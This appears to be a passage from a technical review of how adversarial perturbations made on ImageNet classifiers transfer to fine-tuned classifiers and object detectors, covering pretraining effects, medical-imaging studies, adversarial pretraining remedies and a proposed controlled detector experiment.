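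The ZePAD figures above are for an attacker who knows the victim's encoder and its pretraining data. The paper treats white-box attacks separately. Even without white-box access, an attacker who knew the design could target both public encoders at once. The locally trained encoder would be harder to fool, because the attack would have to transfer without shared weights.

### What heavy fine-tuning would mean for a detector

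The amount of fine-tuning a detector gets depends on at least three settings: the number of backbone layers trained, their learning rate, and the length of training.

A detector with a completely frozen backbone is comparable to a classifier in which only the new layers were trained. Arakelyan and colleagues found that attacks transferred to such classifiers at close to white-box strength. Transfer changed little when the classifiers had three new layers instead of one, which suggests that a larger head offers little protection by itself. But a detection head is a much bigger change than two extra layers, and it may use feature maps that a classifier never uses directly.

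Torchvision's default freezes less than 1% of the backbone's weights, so by number of weights it is almost full fine-tuning. But the frozen part is the earliest part, which L4A attacks. The same detector could therefore count as heavily fine-tuned for an attack on late features and as frozen for an attack on the first layer.

Zhou and colleagues varied the encoder's learning rate during the first stage of Gen-AF. They fine-tuned a SimCLR encoder, pretrained on CIFAR10, on STL10 and kept the classifier's learning rate at 0.005. In the table, attack success is the percentage of images on which the perturbation changed the classifier's prediction.

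| Encoder's learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 77.8 | 75.9 | 12.7 |
| 0.001 | 56.1 | 54.9 | 11.9 |
| 0.01 | 24.5 | 22.1 | 31.5 |

Raising the learning rate tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, lowered clean accuracy by 22 points but barely changed the attack's success. At 0.01 the classifier was nearly useless, and the perturbations changed its answers more often. Larger updates therefore did not give more protection here. However, every row includes training against perturbations, so ordinary fine-tuning without it could behave differently.

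Longer fine-tuning has no guaranteed effect either. Ban and Dong's STL10 classifier became easier to fool as fine-tuning continued. Training a detector on COCO takes far longer and also teaches it to locate objects, so it may change the features in ways that a short classification run does not.

A detector experiment could change one of these settings at a time. Torchvision lets users choose how many of the ResNet-50 backbone's five blocks to train, from none to all. An experimenter could train a detector from the V1 weights at each setting, then attack it and an unrelated detector with perturbations made on V1 and on V2. If inherited weights drive the transfer, the advantage of V1 perturbations over V2 perturbations should be largest with the backbone frozen and shrink as more blocks are trained. Repeating the test with different learning rates and schedules would show whether any remaining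 advantage depends on how far the weights have moved.

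## Training from scratch or from a different pretraining

The most direct way to measure the effect of inherited weights is to train the same victim model from ImageNet weights and again from random weights, then attack both versions from the same source model. In experiments with classifiers, victims that started from ImageNet weights were often easier to fool, though not on every task.

### Medical classifiers with and without ImageNet weights

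In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers for three tasks: finding diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, labeling 14 conditions in chest X-rays, and finding metastatic breast cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes. For each task, they trained four copies each of Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 on the same images, two starting from ImageNet weights and two from random weights. Each victim could therefore be attacked with images made on separately trained models with either kind of starting weights.

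They attacked with FGSM and with 20 steps of PGD. They limited the perturbations to about 2.5 gray levels on the 0 to 255 scale, the largest size at which the changes still looked subtle in all three kinds of image. Perturbations with randomly shuffled pixels caused almost no errors, so the size of the changes alone doesn't explain the results.

The table gives the AUC, averaged over the two attacks and the two architectures. In a two-class task, AUC is the probability that the model gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and one that ranks every such pair wrongly scores 0.

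| Architectures | Source | Victim | Eye | Chest | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack | none | random | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same | random | random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | ImageNet | random | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Same | random | ImageNet | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Different | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
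| Different | random | random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | ImageNet | random | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Different | random | ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

On the eye and chest images, perturbations transferred better between two pretrained models than between two randomly initialized ones, even when the architectures differed. On the pathology images, they transferred better between the randomly initialized models.

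That comparison, the paper's main one, changes the source and the victim together. The mixed pairs, in which only one of the two models was pretrained, allow a fairer test. With a pretrained source of the same architecture, the eye classifier's AUC fell to 0.00 if the victim was also pretrained, but only to 0.63 if the victim had started from random weights. With a randomly initialized source, pretrained victims kept a higher AUC than randomly initialized ones (0.80 against 0.44), so pretrained victims were not simply more fragile.

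The difference of differences combines these four numbers. Both kinds of matched pair count as matches here, so the result has to be halved. For the eye images and the same architecture, it is

[(0.80 − 0.00) + (0.63 − 0.44)] / 2 = 0.50

| Extra AUC lost when source and victim had the same kind of start | Eye | Chest | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Different architectures | 0.39 | 0.05 | −0.01 |

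Even in pathology, matching initialization helped the attacker when the architecture was the same. The results there appear reversed because adversarial images transferred so easily between the randomly initialized models.

### Starting weights or ImageNet photographs?

Two pretrained copies of Inception-v3 started from identical weights. Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 were both pretrained on ImageNet but have no weights in common, so the 0.39 for eye classifiers with different architectures can't come from inherited weights. Bortsova and colleagues draw the same conclusion and suggest that pretrained networks also resemble each other because they keep some of the features they learned from ImageNet.

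Their table also allows a rough estimate of how much identical starting weights help the attacker. Matching the architecture gives two models the same starting weights only when both are pretrained, so if those weights matter, matching should help the attacker more in that case. In the eye task, it lowered AUC by a further 0.24 between pretrained models and 0.11 between randomly initialized ones. The figures were 0.19 and 0.16 for chest X-rays, and 0.14 and 0.30 for pathology. Only the eye result suggests a substantial effect of identical starting weights, and it may be an underestimate because the AUC had already reached zero.

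Bortsova and colleagues found that adversarial images transferred best between pretrained models on the tasks where pretraining had improved accuracy most. Pretraining raised AUC on clean images by 0.08 in the eye task, by 0.03 in the chest task and not at all in pathology. They attribute this pattern to networks keeping more of their ImageNet features when those features are useful for the new task.

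Three tasks are too few to establish this, and the pathology models also had more than three times as many training images as the others, so their weights may have moved further from their pretrained values. When Bortsova and colleagues trained the victims on a tenth as many images, pretraining slightly increased transfer in pathology too, although it lowered clean AUC from 0.81 to 0.79. With the same architecture, pretrained pathology victims kept 93% of their clean AUC and randomly initialized ones kept 96%. In the eye task, pretrained victims kept 15% and randomly initialized ones kept 99%, but the randomly initialized eye classifier hardly worked on clean images, with an AUC of 0.61.

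Shared training images also matter. In the main experiment, the source and victim models trained on the same medical images. When Bortsova and colleagues instead trained a randomly initialized source on a separate half of the data, the victim's AUC under attack rose from 0.41 to 0.67 in pathology, from 0.44 to 0.56 in the eye task and from 0.48 to 0.56 in the chest task. Much of the strong transfer between randomly initialized pathology models therefore depended on shared images.

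Every source model in the medical experiments had been trained on its target's task, whereas a plain ImageNet classifier used to attack a COCO detector has never been trained on detection. The medical results may therefore overstate how well such an attack would work.

### Transfer between random starts

Two networks that start from independent random weights can develop similar weaknesses very early in training. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) measured the angle between two such networks' adversarial perturbations after every training step. The perturbations began to align within the first few steps, before either network's accuracy had improved. The linear example with independent random signs leaves out this effect.

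*TREND* (2020) reports that initialization has little influence on transfer. For ten ResNet-18 classifiers with different random seeds, an average of 8,166 adversarial CIFAR-10 images transferred, with a variation of only 104. But the test compared only random starts, so it doesn't show what happens when the victim starts from the source's own weights. The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, mattered more. Perturbations made on networks trained with stochastic gradient descent transferred well to networks trained with the Adam optimizer, but not the other way round.

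### Inherited non-robust features

In *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023) attribute the fragility of fine-tuned networks to non-robust features, which are patterns that help a network classify ordinary images but that a tiny change to the pixels can disrupt. If a classifier learns such features from ImageNet and fine-tuning preserves them, the new network inherits the weakness.

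The researchers trained ResNet-18 classifiers on seven datasets. Six contain photographs of subjects such as pets, flowers, cars and food, and the seventh, which they made, contains images of letters. The table gives average accuracy in percent on clean images and under ten steps of PGD applied directly to each model.

| Training | Clean images | Under direct attack |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 78.2 | 55.5 |
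| From ImageNet, new layer only | 72.0 | 3.3 |
| From ImageNet, whole network | 90.2 | 16.7 |

Fine-tuning the whole network made the model more accurate and somewhat more robust than training only the new layer did, but the models trained from scratch were the most robust to the attack.

A stronger attack removes most of that advantage. Zhang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, at the same stated budget. On the six photograph datasets, the models trained from scratch averaged 48.1% accuracy under PGD but 7.8% under AutoAttack, while the fine-tuned models averaged 19.0% and 3.5%. The gap between the two groups shrank from 29 points to about 4, which means PGD had missed many perturbations that fool the models trained from scratch.

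Two of Zhang and colleagues' results contradict their statement that the fine-tuned models were less robust by every measure. The fine-tuned flower classifier was more accurate than the one trained from scratch under AutoAttack (11.4% against 3.5%), and the fine-tuned food classifier was slightly more accurate than its counterpart under a larger FGSM attack.

### A universal perturbation made on the ImageNet model

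One test by Zhang and colleagues comes much closer to the question about detectors, because it used an ordinary ImageNet classifier as the source of the attack, as an attack on a detector would. They computed a universal perturbation on that classifier and added it to the images given to both groups of models, which had the same architecture and learned the same tasks. The perturbation clearly lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned models but had almost no effect on the models trained from scratch.

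This is good evidence that ImageNet pretraining made the victims more vulnerable to that perturbation, but the perturbation came from only one source model. Making another on a ResNet-18 from a different ImageNet training run would have shown whether the attack needed the exact weights the victims inherited. The fine-tuned models were also easier to fool by direct attack, so part of the difference may be general fragility. A single universal perturbation is also a weak test of whether models trained from scratch are safe, because a separate perturbation for each image might have affected them too.

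Zhang and colleagues give two other reasons to think that the fine-tuned models inherited the weakness. They compared the networks' features using canonical correlation analysis, which measures how closely two sets of features vary together. On most datasets, the fine-tuned network's features were more similar to those of the ImageNet network than to those of the network trained from scratch. They also computed a universal perturbation on the fully trained letter classifier and tested it on earlier versions of that classifier from during training. The perturbation already had a high success rate at the beginning, when the network had learned little from the letters.

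A universal perturbation that made the fine-tuned network classify images as the letter A looked like noise, but the network classified that noise alone as an A with 100% confidence. The corresponding perturbation for the network trained from scratch showed visible parts of the letter.

Fine-tuned networks tended to lose a larger share of their accuracy under attack when the new dataset was less like ImageNet. They lost more than 97% of it on CIFAR10 and the letters, where full fine-tuning had given nearly the same clean accuracy as training from scratch. This fits poorly with the medical results, in which pretraining increased transfer most where it improved accuracy most, but Zhang and colleagues attacked the fine-tuned models directly rather than measuring transfer. COCO's everyday photographs resemble ImageNet's more than letters do, so if the pattern holds for detectors, COCO models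 should be among the less vulnerable.

The pretraining dataset also affects accuracy under attack. Zhang and colleagues pretrained one network on ten ImageNet animal classes and another on CIFAR10, using 50,000 images each, then fine-tuned both on pet photographs. The CIFAR10 network was less accurate on clean images (62.9% against 75.9%) but more accurate under attack (26.5% against 17.0%). Among networks pretrained on the full ImageNet, larger ones had higher average accuracy under attack, from 16.7% for ResNet-18 to 29.6% for the largest network they tried.

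### Changing the pretraining to remove the weakness

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose starts with adversarial pretraining, in which the ImageNet network learns from perturbed images. During fine-tuning, they then add a penalty on how steeply the features change:

L = C + λ · (1/n) Σᵢ maxₓ′ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖xᵢ − x′‖

C is the ordinary classification loss, f gives the network's features, and x′ ranges over images within the perturbation budget of xᵢ. The fraction is large when a small change to the image causes a large change in the features. With λ set to 500, training favors features that change more gradually.

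The next table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets, in percent, with PGD again as the attack.

| Method | Clean images | Under direct attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning | 90.2 | 16.7 |
| Adversarial pretraining, ordinary fine-tuning | 84.7 | 70.4 |
| Ordinary pretraining, adversarial fine-tuning | 77.7 | 65.1 |
| Adversarial pretraining and fine-tuning | 79.9 | 74.7 |
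| Adversarial pretraining, steepness penalty | 85.1 | 76.4 |

Most of the improvement came from adversarial pretraining alone. A network can evidently inherit robustness as well as fragility from pretraining, and here the robustness survived ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network. The figures may be too favorable, since tests with the same PGD attack greatly overestimated the robustness of the models trained from scratch.

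### Detectors with adversarially pretrained backbones

Detectors can use adversarially pretrained backbones without losing accuracy on clean images. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, starting from ResNet-50s with either ordinary or adversarial pretraining. In every detection and segmentation task, the best adversarially pretrained backbone gave higher average precision than the ordinary one. Those comparisons used clean images, so they don't show whether the detectors became harder to attack.

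Li and colleagues (2025) took an adversarially pretrained ResNet-50 from that work and did attack the detectors. They found that an adversarially pretrained backbone was essential for making a detector robust. Detectors that started from one kept more of their average precision under direct attack than those with an ordinary ImageNet backbone, even when both had been adversarially trained on detection images. All the detectors with adversarially pretrained backbones had this further training, so the results don't show how much robustness would survive ordinary fine-tuning on COCO.

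Classifiers show a similar dependence on pretraining. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) studied methods such as LoRA that train only a few weights. Applied to an ordinary pretrained model, these methods produced classifiers with little or much reduced robustness, even when fine-tuning included adversarial training. With a robust pretrained model, training only a linear layer sometimes worked better than fine-tuning the whole network, because it preserved more of the pretrained model's robustness.

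### Direct and transferred attacks

Robustness to direct attacks does imply some resistance to transferred ones. Let δₛ be a perturbation made on a source model within the budget ε. An attacker with the victim's weights could have chosen the same perturbation, so

max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ≥ L(f(x + δₛ), y)

Bortsova and colleagues call it an open question whether adversarial pretraining would protect against transferred perturbations. It could help overall, because the network would learn to be robust on a larger and more varied set of images. But earlier work found adversarial training less effective against transferred attacks than against direct ones. If no perturbation within the budget can fool a model, a transferred one can't either, so at the same budget this result can happen only if the direct attack missed perturbations that would have fooled the model.

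A detector that is easy to attack directly can still be hard to fool by transfer. Of the detectors compared in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024), a YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone had the largest mAP drop under direct attack (43.38%) but the smallest average drop from perturbations made on other detectors (4.41%).

Li and colleagues also tested perturbations from one detector on another and found that they transferred more easily when the two shared a backbone. The survey reports the same general tendency, but a shared backbone did not always produce a large drop. Both tests used detectors as sources, so they don't show how well perturbations made on the original ImageNet classifier would work. A robust backbone's success against direct attacks also doesn't show that shared weights cause transfer because, as with the XCiT classifiers, robust features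 would help the victim whichever source the attacker used.

### The missing detector experiment

None of these papers compares how well adversarial images made on one classifier fool a detector trained from ImageNet weights and the same detector trained from scratch. Training the second detector is feasible, since *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-Training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2019) showed that COCO detectors can reach similar accuracy from random weights if they are trained for long enough.

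Four queries on a preprint server did not find this experiment. They covered classifier-made attacks on pretrained and scratch-trained detectors, the robustness of scratch-trained detectors, classifier-made attacks on YOLOv5, YOLOv7, YOLOv8 and YOLOX, and the effect of random initialization on transfer. The search did not cover journals or the wider web, so the experiment may exist.

The closest papers answer different questions. *Relevance Attack on Detectors* (2020) tests perturbations made on an Inception-v3 classifier against eight COCO detectors, but the results could differ between detectors for many reasons besides their starting weights. Lu and colleagues used only one set of COCO weights for each detector they attacked. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) covers several newer YOLO versions, but its attacks are patches computed on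 detectors rather than classifiers.

A standard YOLOv5 starts from random weights, so attacking it with perturbations from an ImageNet classifier would show how much damage is possible without ImageNet pretraining. Measuring how much that pretraining adds would also require attacking a second YOLOv5 whose backbone started from ImageNet weights.

A controlled experiment could compare two Faster R-CNN detectors with ResNet-50 backbones, one started from PyTorch's V1 weights and the other from random weights. Both would need the same COCO images, optimizer and training length. They would also need the same kind of normalization, because torchvision by default freezes the backbone's batch-normalization constants, and a network trained from scratch has none from ImageNet. The experimenter would then attack both detectors with perturbations made on V1 and on V2, using a perturbation budget that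 leaves both detectors partly working.

Some invented numbers show how the results would separate the causes:

| Source | mAP lost, ImageNet start | mAP lost, random start |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 30 | 18 |
| V2 | 24 | 17 |

With V1 as the source, the pretrained detector loses 12 points more mAP than the one trained from scratch. With V2, which shares no weights with either detector, the gap is still 7 points. Inheriting V1's exact weights would therefore account for (30 − 24) − (18 − 17) = 5 of the 12 points. The other 7 could come from features that ImageNet networks share, or the pretrained detector could be more fragile in general. Testing a third source never trained on ImageNet would help distinguish these explanations, because a detector that is more fragile in general should lose more mAP under that source's perturbations too.
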